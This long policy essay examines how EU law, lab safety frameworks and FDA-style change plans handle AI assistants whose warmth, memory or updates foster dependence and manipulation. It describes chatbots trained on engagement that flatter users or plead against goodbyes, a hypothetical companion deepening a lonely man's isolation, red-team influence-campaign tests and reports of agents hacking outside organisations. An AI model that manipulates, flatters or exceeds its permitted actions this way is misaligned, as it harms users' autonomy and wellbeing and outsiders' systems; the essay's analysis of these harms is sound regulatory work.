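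A one-week test cannot detect an effect that appears in the third month, however many people take part. Release schedules seldom leave time for longer tests. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, gives at least 20 business days as a suitable period for most evaluations, including design and analysis. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the conversations alone took 20 weekdays. OpenAI updated GPT-4o about every ten weeks in its first year in ChatGPT, so a six-month trial of one version would have produced results only after at least two further updates.

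Testers could run the long trial once, find a quick measure that predicts its result, and check that measure on each new version. Akbulut and colleagues considered using manipulative cues as the measure, but their results made that look doubtful. Warmth is probably a better candidate, because Kirk and colleagues could score it in released models without recruiting participants. But they established the link between warmth and attachment using one open model and short daily chats, and nobody knows how well it holds for an assistant with a year of memories.

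### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most advanced general-purpose models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model has this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The chapter's chairs assumed when drafting it that it would bind only about 5 to 15 providers. Every provider that signs must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

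The process for assessing manipulation risk is fairly demanding on paper. The provider writes scenarios of how the harm could occur. It gathers evidence from outside the model, which may include interviews with vulnerable groups, and tests the model's capabilities, tendencies and effects. It then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be and compares the result with measurable risk tiers set in advance, at least one of which the model must not have reached. The provider may release the model only if it judges the risk acceptable, and only after sending a report to the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these rules. Tests must also match the expected context of use, so on a natural reading, a provider that sells an assistant with memory should test the model with memory switched on.

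The Code defines harmful manipulation as "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, aimed at "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". Harm to a single dependent user like the clerk therefore falls outside the definition. Some of the wording resembles his evenings, since it specifically mentions conversations over many turns and influence that people cannot reasonably detect. But the definition covers him only as one of a very large number of people whom a model is steering in the same way, and even then "targeting" describes a campaign better than a habit that a model picked up from users' ratings.

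The Code might cover dependence across a whole population in another way, since it lists public mental health among the examples that providers must draw on when they look for further systemic risks. To qualify, a risk has to be specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. Widespread dependence could meet the last two conditions, but the first is harder to meet because Kirk and colleagues produced attachment with an ordinary open model. The provider is the first to judge whether a risk qualifies, and it has little incentive to find an extra one.

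### How the laboratories' frameworks treat persuasion

OpenAI once went further than the Code does now. Its first Preparedness Framework, a policy on severe risks, tracked persuasion as one of four categories, and the top level described a model that could get almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI removed persuasion in April 2025, about a week before the sycophantic GPT-4o update. It planned to address persuasion instead through its written rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse. In Fortune (2025), Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe said OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected to a separate change that ended the requirement to safety-test fine-tuned models. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi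 rejected the company's argument that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm. Thezvi conceded that much of the response has to come from society, but argued that this did not excuse OpenAI.

In 2026, OpenAI again listed harmful manipulation as a risk, but in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the EU Code and a Californian law. The framework gives influence operations and election interference as examples, and OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory". It estimates the probability and severity of harm and publishes tiers for the other three compulsory risks, but not for manipulation. That is hard to reconcile with the Code, which lets a provider omit tiers only for risks outside the compulsory four. The published framework is a summary, so the version that goes to the AI Office may contain more.

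OpenAI's reason is that monitoring after release may deal with manipulation better than testing beforehand. This is plausible for influence operations, because a coordinated campaign is visible across many accounts rather than in any one reply. The argument applies at least as well to user dependence, but only if the monitoring looks for it.

Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), published in April, keeps the threshold and still labels it exploratory. A model reaches it if the model can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, and this would reasonably result in additional harm at severe scale. The framework classifies this as misuse, so the threshold concerns someone who uses the model to manipulate other people. The April version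 also introduced lower thresholds for significant but not severe harm. These exist for weapons and for AI research and misalignment, but not for manipulation, where a lower threshold would have come closest to covering ordinary users.

After the first release of a frontier model, Google DeepMind repeats the full assessment only if a later version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, in a way that could undermine the case for release. An update that made the model warmer but no more capable would probably not trigger another full assessment. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, from the newsletter frontierrisk, calls this version of the framework an improvement overall but criticises its reliance on internal judgement, with limited accountability to anyone outside the company.

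Anthropic's voluntary policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), has been in force since 8 July. According to a company page updated later that month, its thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research, but not manipulation. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which exists to satisfy regulators, does cover manipulation. The company may have added it after announcing the framework in December 2025, because the list of risks in that announcement did not mention it.

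The tests Anthropic has described are about malicious users. hugobowne's *Agentic Influence Campaigns* summarises one from the release of Claude Mythos Preview, in which a version of the model with reduced safety training tried to run influence campaigns on a simulated social media platform, including one to suppress voting. Anthropic also tested Claude Sonnet 5 for autonomous influence operations. Anthropic measures sycophancy too, and OpenAI promised after the GPT-4o episode to let behaviour problems block a release. These checks are closer to the clerk's situation than anything in the frameworks, but neither company has published a threshold at which their results would lead it to hold a model back.

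This looseness extends beyond manipulation. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear authority over decisions.

### Coarse tests, staged release and outside testers

Testing before release is still useful because it is very likely to detect common harms, even though it can easily miss rare ones. On the companion app PolyBuzz, 59% of farewells drew a manipulative reply, so a tester who said goodbye ten times would have had about a 1 in 7,500 chance of seeing none. Even on Chai, where the rate was 13.5%, a tester who said goodbye thirty times would have missed the behaviour only about 1% of the time. A small set of questions on sycophancy would probably have caught the problem with the GPT-4o update, but OpenAI's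 release process included no such questions.

There is a good case for requiring inexpensive tests, provided nobody takes a pass as proof of safety. OpenAI's governance framework similarly treats a one-off capability test as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people may get more out of the model later.

Staged release partly solves the problem of numbers. The Code lists it as an example of a safety measure, in which the provider starts with vetted users or widens access as evidence comes in. Releasing an update to 1% of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in April 2025 would have reached five million people, including about 5,000 from a group that makes up one in a thousand users. But those 5,000 people would then be test subjects, most of them without knowing it. A larger test also doesn't help if the provider measures the wrong thing, as OpenAI did when it tested the GPT-4o update.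 To detect dependence, a provider would have to keep a random group on the old version for months and compare how the two groups' lives were going, which approval ratings don't measure.

Another weakness of testing before release is that the company grading the test also wants to sell the model. To address this, the Code requires independent evaluators before release, with two exceptions. One applies when the provider has searched and found nobody qualified. The other covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed, meaning it scores no higher on quick capability tests and has no known differences likely to raise the risk materially. A model whose manner has changed could avoid outside testing under this second exception if the provider expected the change to be subtle, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

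Under the Code, outside evaluators also get free access to the model after release, including a version with the fewest safeguards, unless the same exception applies. The provider may not retaliate against them for publishing and normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days. Some of this already happens voluntarily. Anthropic has worked with the UK and US governments' AI testing institutes and with METR, an independent evaluator.

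The Code's list of what evaluators should receive before release covers the model's internal workings, system prompt and relevant training data, but not users' conversation histories, which there are sound privacy reasons to leave out. This access is more useful for checking whether a model could run a propaganda campaign than for studying dependence. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that the AI Office met the Code's signatories on 17 July 2026 and discussed how information on real-world use could complement tests before release.

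## When an updated or adapted system counts as a new product

A test covers only the version tested, so product law needs a rule for when a changed product counts as a new one. The AI Act's rule is its definition of substantial modification. A high-risk system that is substantially modified legally becomes a new system and needs a new conformity assessment. A customer or other company that makes such a change takes on the provider's duties. The rule does not apply to most chatbots. It works tolerably well for a provider's planned, dated updates, but much less well for a system that changes a little with every conversation.

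### Three questions about a change

Under Article 3(23) of the Act, the answer depends on three questions. Did the provider foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment? Does the change affect compliance with the high-risk requirements, such as those on accuracy, robustness and human oversight? Does it alter the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system? As a formula,

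substantial modification = not planned AND (affects compliance OR alters purpose)

Article 43(4) applies the first question to systems that keep learning after release. A change to such a system is not substantial if the provider "pre-determined" it at the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation, according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, which does not yet show the 2026 amendments. The Commission's *Recital 128* page, which contains part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that the provider must also have assessed the change at that point.

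The preamble is also stricter than the definition because it covers any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system, whereas the definition requires that compliance "is affected". But the preamble only helps courts to interpret the law and does not bind like the articles, so a provider could argue that an update with uncertain effects is not substantial until someone demonstrates an effect. That could take a long time when a system's influence builds up over months.

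A new assessment may also be less demanding than it sounds. For every use in Annex III except biometrics, the provider assesses its own system without an outside body. The same company therefore decides whether its update is substantial and, if so, whether the updated system passes. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that, under the EU's general guide to product rules, the Blue Guide, the company can also skip tests on anything the change did not affect. The paper comes from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank whose members include regulators and technology companies.

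According to AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, high-risk systems already on the market when the high-risk rules begin to apply do not have to follow them unless their design later changes significantly. Systems for public authorities have their own deadline. The exemption for existing systems gives providers some reason to release early and describe later updates as minor.

### Memory, a new model and retraining

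*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sorts changes to an AI system after release into three groups. The paper is about agents, which plan and carry out tasks using other software, but the groups also fit a chatbot with memory.

| Type of change | Examples | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipated adaptation | Adjusting within a conversation, looking up documents, choosing from a documented list of tools | No, if the provider foresaw, tested and documented it |
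| Continuous learning | Updating the model's weights with data from use | Possibly, unless the initial assessment covered it |
| Emergent drift | Memory that gradually shifts behaviour, unforeseen uses of tools, ways around human oversight | Hard to determine, because the provider may be unable to detect or describe the change |

The payroll clerk's assistant is not high-risk, but a chatbot his employer buys to talk to staff about their work and recommend people for promotion would be, under Annex III. Suppose the provider assessed that chatbot without memory and adds memory a year later. The provider had not planned the change at the time of the assessment, and the chatbot's purpose stays the same, so the change is a substantial modification only if it affects compliance, for example by making the recommendations less accurate. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests, a user profile barely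 affected inappropriate agreement in some models and raised it sharply in others. Adding memory could therefore be a substantial modification in some products but not in others.

If the provider had included memory in the original assessment, switching it on would be a planned change. But the provider could not have assessed what the chatbot's notes would contain a year later. By then the chatbot might favour employees who confide in it, even though nobody had released an update. Nannini and colleagues would treat this change in behaviour as emergent drift.

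In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) argue that a model with memory remains the same model, because stored notes change only the input it receives. Their argument is about models, however, and they accept that memory may still count as adapting the system. Article 3(23) is about systems, so a provider cannot rely on their argument to leave memory out of its assessment.

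A swapped model is easier to judge, because the change has a date and testers can run both versions side by side. CERRE gives the example of a vendor that replaces the general-purpose model inside a hiring tool with a newer one, which significantly affects the tool's accuracy. Whether the change is substantial depends on whether the initial assessment anticipated such an upgrade. It should not be enough for the assessment to say that the vendor may upgrade the model, since a new model can change every reply and the vendor may not know how. But if the supplier updates the model every ten weeks, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, the vendor could face five reassessments a year.

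Whether a continuously retrained system counts as a new product depends largely on the limits the provider set beforehand. In another of CERRE's examples, an employer retrains its hiring tool on the latest twelve months of applications, and the tool's performance shifts slightly across demographic groups. If the provider planned for this and the shift stays within the assessed limits, the change falls under the exemption for learning systems. Those limits need to cover small groups as well as averages, or they could miss targeting like that in Williams and Carroll's experiment.

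Some changes involve no new code or training. CERRE describes a personnel department that uses the vendor's settings to lower the cut-off for its shortlist, which may change the tool's risks. CERRE also says guidance should address revised system prompts that unlock new capabilities.

If a provider A/B tests an updated high-risk system on some of its live users, the test might count as either development or release of the new version. If it counts as release and the update is substantial, the provider has to complete the new assessment before the test. The Act exempts development work before release, except for "testing in real-world conditions". High-risk systems have a separate, regulated route for such testing, with informed consent and official oversight. CERRE finds no equivalent for general-purpose models or for systems outside the high-risk class.

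### The difficulty of declaring changes in advance

The exemption for planned changes depends on a provider being able to describe how its system will change. Pacchiardi and colleagues considered whether a provider could calculate how far a given amount of further training could shift a model's behaviour, and assess the whole range before release. They knew of no technique for this and doubted that one would appear soon. The effect of further training on a deep-learning model depends on the data, and in general nobody can work it out before seeing that data, which for the promotion chatbot would include whatever managers reward next year.

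A provider can get around the problem by declaring changes very broadly. CERRE points out that the scope of the initial assessment is a strategic choice, because a wider scope means fewer reassessments later. A statement such as "the system adapts its advice to each employee" would cover almost anything memory might do. The preamble's requirement to assess declared changes should rule this out, since nobody can assess a change that vague. But when the provider does its own assessment, no outside body reads the statement before sale.

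Setting limits on results is more practical. The provider of the promotion chatbot could commit to running the same tests after each round of training and holding back any version whose rate of inappropriate agreement had risen by more than two percentage points. The provider would need a good test and the willingness to act on the result, but would not need to predict anything.

This works less well for memory, because there is no new version to hold back. If 10,000 employees use the chatbot, it works from 10,000 different sets of notes that change daily. Tests with invented profiles give only a rough idea of how it behaves with real ones.

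### Two measures of behavioural change

Pacchiardi and colleagues also looked at how to tell whether a modified general-purpose model is different enough to count as a new one. They propose two measures. One compares what the models can do. Testers give each model a level in four cognitive domains and add up the differences:

d = |A₁ − B₁| + |A₂ − B₂| + |A₃ − B₃| + |A₄ − B₄|

Here A₁ to A₄ are the original model's levels and B₁ to B₄ are the modified model's. The modified model counts as new if d exceeds a threshold, which Pacchiardi and colleagues leave to policymakers.

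They prefer this sum to the largest single difference because successive changes in the same direction add up, which helps catch gradual change. Suppose the threshold is 1 and each update raises one capability by 0.2. No update counts as new compared with the one before it, but the sixth differs from the original by 1.2. CERRE suggests a similar safeguard for high-risk systems, a periodic check on whether minor updates have added up to a substantial modification. It adds that regulators should weigh the benefit against the extra work for companies.

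The other measure compares answers to individual multiple-choice questions. It is called CAPA, short for chance adjusted probability agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that both models choose the same option, averaged over all questions. Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracy would agree by chance. A score of 1 means the models always make the same choice, and 0 means they agree no more often than they would by chance.

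An invented example shows what these measures can miss. A provider makes its assistant much warmer, so that it jokes, talks about its feelings and shows an interest in being the user's friend. Its capabilities stay the same, and it gives the same answers to a set of general-knowledge questions. The provider then tests both versions on another 100 questions, each with four options, in which the user hints at a wrong answer. The original corrects the user on 90 and goes along with the hint on 10. The warmer version corrects the user on only 50 and goes along with the hint on the other 50, including the same 10.

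| Comparison | Original | Warmer version | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability levels in four domains | 5, 4, 6, 5 | 5, 4, 6, 5 | Distance 0 |
| General-knowledge questions | – | Same answers | Agreement 1 |
| Questions with a wrong hint | Corrects 90 of 100 | Corrects 50 of 100 | Agreement 0.25 |

The last figure comes from the formula. The two versions choose the same option on 60 questions, so observed agreement is 0.6. Expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.5 for correct answers plus 0.1 × 0.5 × ⅓ for wrong ones, or about 0.467. The score is therefore (0.6 − 0.467) / (1 − 0.467) = 0.25. The two versions look the same on the capability measure and the general-knowledge questions. The difference appears only on questions written to detect agreement with the user, and even these would not measure attachment.

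Pacchiardi and colleagues favour the capability measure because a general-purpose model is defined by the range of tasks it can do. That is sensible for their question, but a measure based on task range is a poor guide to relational influence. They recognise that a model's tendencies, and so its risks, may change while its capabilities stay the same. They suggest adding a profile of those tendencies but leave it to future work.

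They also classify steering a model's internal activity as a technique that does not directly modify the underlying model. Kirk and colleagues used such steering to make the warm and cold versions in their month-long trial. On this view, every participant in that trial used the same model, although some versions produced much more attachment than others.

Indicators that are easier to measure have the same weakness. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest that the amount of computing power, data or money used for a modification might predict how far behaviour shifts, once experiments have established the link. But a new system prompt, written in an evening, can make an assistant warmer without any training, so these indicators could miss the change.

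### Chatbots with no assessed baseline

All these comparisons need a starting point, which for a high-risk system is the version the provider assessed before sale. Most companion chatbots and general assistants are not high-risk, so they never had a conformity assessment and have no such version. CERRE concludes that the rules on substantial modification do not apply to general-purpose systems in the same way.

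Chatbots usually fall outside both routes into the high-risk class. Companionship is not an Annex III use, and the route for regulated products applies mainly to safety components. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) narrowed that term to systems intended to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, and excluded systems that serve only user assistance or convenience. A chatbot does not become a safety component merely by being built into a regulated product such as a toy.

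The European Commission accepted comments on its draft classification guidelines until 23 July 2026, according to its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page. These guidelines help providers classify a system, but not decide whether an update has made it a new one. The Commission planned separate guidelines on substantial modification, which are listed in EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. CERRE was still awaiting them in June 2026.

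A general assistant can become high-risk if someone gives it a high-risk purpose. For example, a company that uses one to build a tool for filtering job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system. CERRE finds other cases less clear, such as personnel staff who ask their everyday assistant to compare candidates, or university teachers who use one to write the model answers they mark against. An assistant that acts on its own might also start doing a high-risk task without anyone deciding that it should.

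Other EU product laws do little to fill the gap. Nannini and colleagues conclude that the General Product Safety Regulation probably does not cover AI agents sold as pure software. The Cyber Resilience Act does cover software, but it protects systems against attack and does not stop them from harming users in normal operation. It also may not cover a service that runs entirely on the web. The same reasoning applies to most chatbots.

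### Change control plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed way of approving changes in advance. A manufacturer applying to sell a medical device can include a predetermined change control plan, which lists the changes it intends to make. Once the FDA has authorised the device and the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again, as long as it follows the plan. Congress gave the FDA explicit authority for this in 2022, and the agency finalised its guidance on plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024.

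A plan has three parts. The description of modifications lists each intended change and states whether it happens automatically and whether it affects every device or adapts individual ones to a hospital or patient. The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the software, test the result and deliver the update, including the criteria a new version must meet. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together, and explains how the protocol controls the risks. The changes must also keep the device within its intended use.

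This suits software that looks for signs of stroke on brain scans. The manufacturer might plan to retrain it every six months on scans from new hospitals, and to release a new version only if it finds at least 92% of strokes and wrongly flags no more than 10% of healthy scans (these figures are invented). The plan is easy to check because specialists can establish which patients had a stroke, and every version can be given the same test.

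A general assistant has no comparable set of correct answers to be tested against. Nobody can say with similar confidence whether "wait until you feel ready" was the right thing to tell the clerk, and any harm might appear only after months of similar replies. The assistant also has a much wider range of uses, and it changes partly because of what users tell it, at times the provider doesn't control. Knowing what to measure is a bigger obstacle than personal adaptation, since the FDA's guidance allows for devices that adapt to individual patients.

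Part of such a plan could still work for a chatbot. A provider could list what its memory may store, test each release with a fixed set of invented profiles, and block any release that agrees with false beliefs more often than a set limit. This would be a reasonable control on sycophancy, but it would do much less about dependence because no quick test yet predicts dependence reliably.

The FDA's approach also benefits from outside review, because the agency examines the plan and can refuse one that is too vague. In the EU, providers of high-risk AI systems in most Annex III categories judge their own plans. If the EU adopted the three-part document without the review, companies could still describe their planned changes so broadly that almost nothing would count as unplanned.

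Update plans declared in advance can fail even for medical software. CERRE imagines a hospital where one system scores patients' risk before surgery, and two others use that score, one to suggest anaesthetic doses and the other to set alarm thresholds on the ward. The provider updates the risk score under such a plan, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. But the other two systems were built around the old scores, so the alarms may now work less well even though nobody has changed them. Updating a model that many chatbots run on could cause similar problems. Hogan Lovells also considers it unclear how the EU's AI Act and medical device rules jointly apply to devices that keep learning.

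### Applying the rule or rebuilding it

There is a good case that the AI Act already deals with adaptive systems. Its definition of AI mentions adaptiveness, and Article 43(4) lets systems keep learning within assessed limits. Nannini and colleagues conclude from this that a high-risk system is non-compliant if its provider cannot show that it stays within those limits and cannot detect when it leaves them. Such a system fails the requirements on oversight, accuracy, robustness, logging and monitoring, so the provider may not sell it in the EU. On this reading, the lack of a technique for bounding behaviour does not excuse the provider, much as a manufacturer may not sell a lift without knowing what load its cables will bear.

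Nannini and colleagues present this as the current legal position, but the Annex III requirements will not apply until December 2027. Even the strict reading excludes only drift that nobody can trace. A provider could save versions of the system's memory, tools and rules at set intervals, compare the system's behaviour with the assessed baseline, and reassess it when the difference passes a threshold. The provider would need to notice changes soon after they happen, but not to predict every change, which Pacchiardi and colleagues consider infeasible.

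Nannini and colleagues say that no validated methods for measuring drift in multi-agent systems have been published yet. Keeping saved memories to trace drift can also conflict with privacy. Spain's data protection authority wants an agent's memory to have strict retention periods and to allow erasure. Nannini and colleagues think that good design can meet these requirements and still let providers trace drift, but a provider that keeps old copies of saved memories for this purpose may be keeping what people want deleted.

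The argument for rebuilding the rule starts from its origins in general product law. Under the Blue Guide, a software update creates a new product only if it changes the product's functions or performance in an unforeseen way, it changes the hazard or increases the risk, and someone then supplies the modified product. Nannini and colleagues argue that this test suits separate updates but not continuous change, and call the mismatch "the deepest structural tension in the current regulatory framework". When a system drifts gradually, there is no single moment of modification, and no one supplies the system again. Article 43(4) solves the supply problem for high-risk AI by requiring a new assessment even if the modified system stays with its current user, but it does not help determine when the system became a new one.

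CERRE prefers to keep the rule and clarify it with criteria, worked examples, and lists of changes that do and do not count. It warns that reading the rule very broadly would discourage companies from improving their systems. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that gave support or input to the series, although the author was responsible for the conclusions. The warning is still reasonable, because if every correction to a system prompt had required a new assessment, OpenAI would have been slower to correct GPT-4o's prompt on the Sunday night after the update.

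For high-risk systems, the strict reading seems workable if regulators accept limits on results instead of predictions. For chatbots, clearer guidance on substantial modification would change little, because there is no assessed version to compare with. The EU would have to create one, for instance by requiring providers of widely used chatbots to record how warm and sycophantic each release is and to explain any large change. This requirement would probably have caught the GPT-4o update, but it would miss the slower change in the clerk's assistant, which came from his notes and conversations rather than a new release.

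## Legal bans on manipulation and what must be proved

The AI Act's bans on manipulation and exploitation, unlike its rule on substantial modification, do not depend on which version of a system was assessed. They have applied since February 2025 to every AI system, whatever its risk class or stated purpose. A company that breaks them risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But a regulator has to show that the system distorted somebody's behaviour, or could have, and that serious harm followed or was likely to, which is hard when the influence happens over months of conversation.

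### The elements of the two bans

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act bans harmful manipulation, and Article 5(1)(b) bans the harmful exploitation of vulnerable people. Both apply to anyone who sells, supplies or uses an AI system, and whether someone did so is rarely in dispute. The table lists what else must be proved, as set out in the February 2025 *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*.

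| Element | Manipulation, Article 5(1)(a) | Exploitation, Article 5(1)(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Method | A subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique | Use of a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
| Effect on behaviour | Material distortion: the person becomes appreciably less able to make an informed decision, and makes one they would not otherwise have made | Material distortion, with no separate test of the ability to make an informed decision |
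| Harm | Significant harm to that person or others, actual or reasonably likely | The same |
| Causation | A plausible link from method to behaviour, and from behaviour to harm | The same |

*Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, describes the guidelines as non-binding. But according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI therapy under the EU AI Act*, they bind the Commission itself unless it can justify departing from them. This matters because the Commission's AI Office now supervises many of the largest chatbots.

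The European Commission counts a technique as "purposefully" manipulative if it objectively aims to influence people in a way that undermines their free choice, even if nobody intended harm. This is looser than the word itself, which seems to require proof that somebody meant to manipulate. The Commission includes systems that learn manipulative techniques from their training data or by gaming feedback from human raters. The ban can therefore cover behaviour like that of the chatbots in Williams and colleagues' experiment, which nobody had told to manipulate. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* likewise concludes that the ban applies even without an intention to manipulate.

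Manipulative behaviour is exempt if it is "merely incidental" and the company has taken appropriate steps against any significant harm that is reasonably likely. The guidelines do not specify how rare incidental behaviour must be. A rate of one manipulative goodbye in five hundred might qualify, but the 59% that De Freitas and colleagues found on PolyBuzz is very unlikely to.

The European Commission also accepts that psychological harm may build up over time without being immediately apparent, and that a practice can break the ban regardless of when the harm is expected. One of its examples is a companion app that uses emotional cues to make people dependent, encourages addiction-like behaviour and may lead to suicidal behaviour. Yulu Pi's objection that fixed checkpoints miss slow effects therefore does not apply to the wording of this ban. The guidelines also describe a lawful companion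 app, which could look much like the first on the day of release. Its human-like design makes users more engaged but is unlikely to cause serious harm or "unhealthy attachment and dependency".

### Four months with a companion that pleads

A hypothetical man of 41, recently divorced and lonely, with a steady job, talks to a companion app every evening for four months. From the second month, the app often answers his goodnight with a message that it will be miserable without him or a plea for ten more minutes. He says goodbye 120 times and receives such pleas 80 times. His evening chats grow from half an hour to two hours, about 150 hours in all. He now sleeps five hours a night and has left his choir, and his doctor has just diagnosed depression. The company trained the model on users' ratings and on how long they stayed, and nobody there wrote the pleas.

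| Element | Evidence | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative technique | 80 pleas in the logs | Fairly easy |
| Vulnerability under Article 5(1)(b) | Loneliness | Fails |
| Material distortion | Longer evenings, the lost choir | Hard |
| Causation | Timing, and little else | Probably fails |
| Significant harm | A diagnosis of depression | Likely to succeed |

The technique is the easiest element to prove because it is in writing. A regulator could also open test accounts and say goodbye a few hundred times, as De Freitas and colleagues did. The company cannot defend itself by saying that no employee chose the words, and it would struggle to call 80 pleas out of 120 goodbyes incidental. The European Commission, citing the Act's preamble, says that the ban also covers influence that people notice and cannot resist. This weakens the defence that the man knew he was talking to software and could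 see that its messages were pleas.

The next element, which includes whether he really could not resist, is harder to prove because the regulator has to identify a decision that he would not otherwise have made. His 80 decisions to stay a little longer were small, and the Commission excludes minor influence. Leaving the choir was a large decision, but the companion never mentioned the choir. In the available experiment, by De Freitas and colleagues, a chatbot's claim to need the user kept people only 26 seconds longer than a neutral goodbye did. At that rate, 80 pleas would account for about 35 minutes of his 150 hours. The pleas may well work better on a lonely man who hears them every night than on a paid participant who hears one, but the experiment did not test that.

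Causation is even harder to prove. The European Commission requires only a plausible or reasonably likely link, but it excludes harm from outside factors that the company could neither control nor reasonably foresee, such as when a person becomes depressed because of events in their own life. A divorce fits that description. In its guidelines, the Commission adds that a system's opacity "may affect the conclusion" about causation, but does not say in whose favour. If a company's records are too poor to show why its model produces pleading messages, that could count against the company or against the regulator.

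The harm itself is probably serious enough. Severity, duration, cumulative effects and the person's vulnerability all count, so diagnosed depression should qualify, though lost sleep alone might not. However, Sciences Po's DIGILAW clinic and BEUC, a European consumer organisation, argue in their 2026 report on companion chatbots that the requirement of significant harm often excludes psychological harm. That seems too strong, since the Commission lists psychological harm as a separate type, although its companion example is as extreme as suicidal behaviour. Under the guidelines, harm to many people weighs more, but the effect on each individual must still be significant. A slight rise in loneliness across a million users, roughly what one would expect from the trials, may therefore never qualify.

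Under the exploitation ban, the regulator would not have to meet the test of informed decision-making, but the ban does not cover the man. The European Commission says that loneliness does not count as a specific social or economic situation, because anyone may experience it. The manipulation ban may still cover the exploitation of loneliness. The exploitation ban could cover the man if he were fifteen or had a long-term mental illness. It might also cover him if he lost his job, since the Commission accepts that even temporary unemployment may count. In each case, the ban would apply only if the companion exploited his age, illness or unemployment, and not just his loneliness.

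### Why adaptation makes the proof harder

The man's AI companion behaves differently from anyone else's. A regulator's test account, with no history and no divorce, might get a polite goodnight every time, so the evidence has to come from real users' logs. The European Commission would normally ask how a technique affects an average member of the group it targets, but where the manipulation is highly personalised, it allows regulators to look at the specific individual instead. This is sensible, but regulators then lose their best evidence because they have no control group to compare with one man.

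Some invented figures show how much that matters. Suppose that over four months 2% of similar users become depressed when their companion says a plain goodnight, and 3% when it pleads. On simple assumptions, the chance that a given depressed user in the second group owes it to the pleading is

(3% − 2%) / 3% ≈ 33%

The chance that the system's pleading caused a particular user's illness exceeds 50% only if pleading more than doubles the risk of that illness. Here it does not, so every ill user would lose in a court that asks whether the pleading more likely than not caused the illness, even though it would have made 10,000 people ill among a million users.

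Regulators can avoid this problem because Article 5 also covers harm that is reasonably likely. They can argue that, across all users, the pleas are likely to harm some, without identifying which ones. It is unclear whether an extra 1% risk is enough. In one of the European Commission's examples, a well-being chatbot breaks the ban if "certain users" can reasonably be expected to follow dangerous advice and suffer serious harm. That wording suggests a small share of users could be enough.

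The regulator would still need to know that the rate without the pleading is 2%. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023), which the Commission's guidelines cite, explains why such a baseline is hard to find. Comparing a person with their earlier self attributes every change to the system, but people also change for other reasons, often for the better. Researchers can try to estimate how someone would have changed without the system, in this case how the divorced man's year would have gone. The company could measure the baseline by switching off the pleas for a random group of users. But it has little reason to create evidence against itself, and Carroll and colleagues note that owners of such systems rarely let outsiders do the research.

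A regulator investigating an ordinary sales trick might find the memo in which someone proposed it. When a model learned the trick, there may be no memo, but the training records can partly replace one. If the model pleaded after 3% of goodbyes before the company trained it on session length and after 60% afterwards, that is good evidence that training selected the behaviour. Carroll and colleagues also suggest testing whether a system adjusts its behaviour to keep its influence. A companion that pleads mostly with the users who give in would look much worse than one that pleads with everybody. This evidence would make the first element close to certain, but it would not show what the pleading did to the man.

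### Who enforces the bans

The Digital Omnibus, the 2026 amendment to the Act, changed who would bring such a case. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), only the AI Office now supervises AI systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same provider, as ChatGPT does. It also supervises systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities will usually still supervise a companion app that runs on another company's model. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* adds that the AI Office gained new powers to investigate. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to the national authorities, so the man would not need a lawyer to start the process.

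The Act's first enforcement test concerns hacking rather than manipulation. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes an EU investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had hacked outside organisations. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. The legal question is whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment. Unlike a break-in, manipulation may have no clear date and no victim who knows about it.

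### What consumer law asks instead

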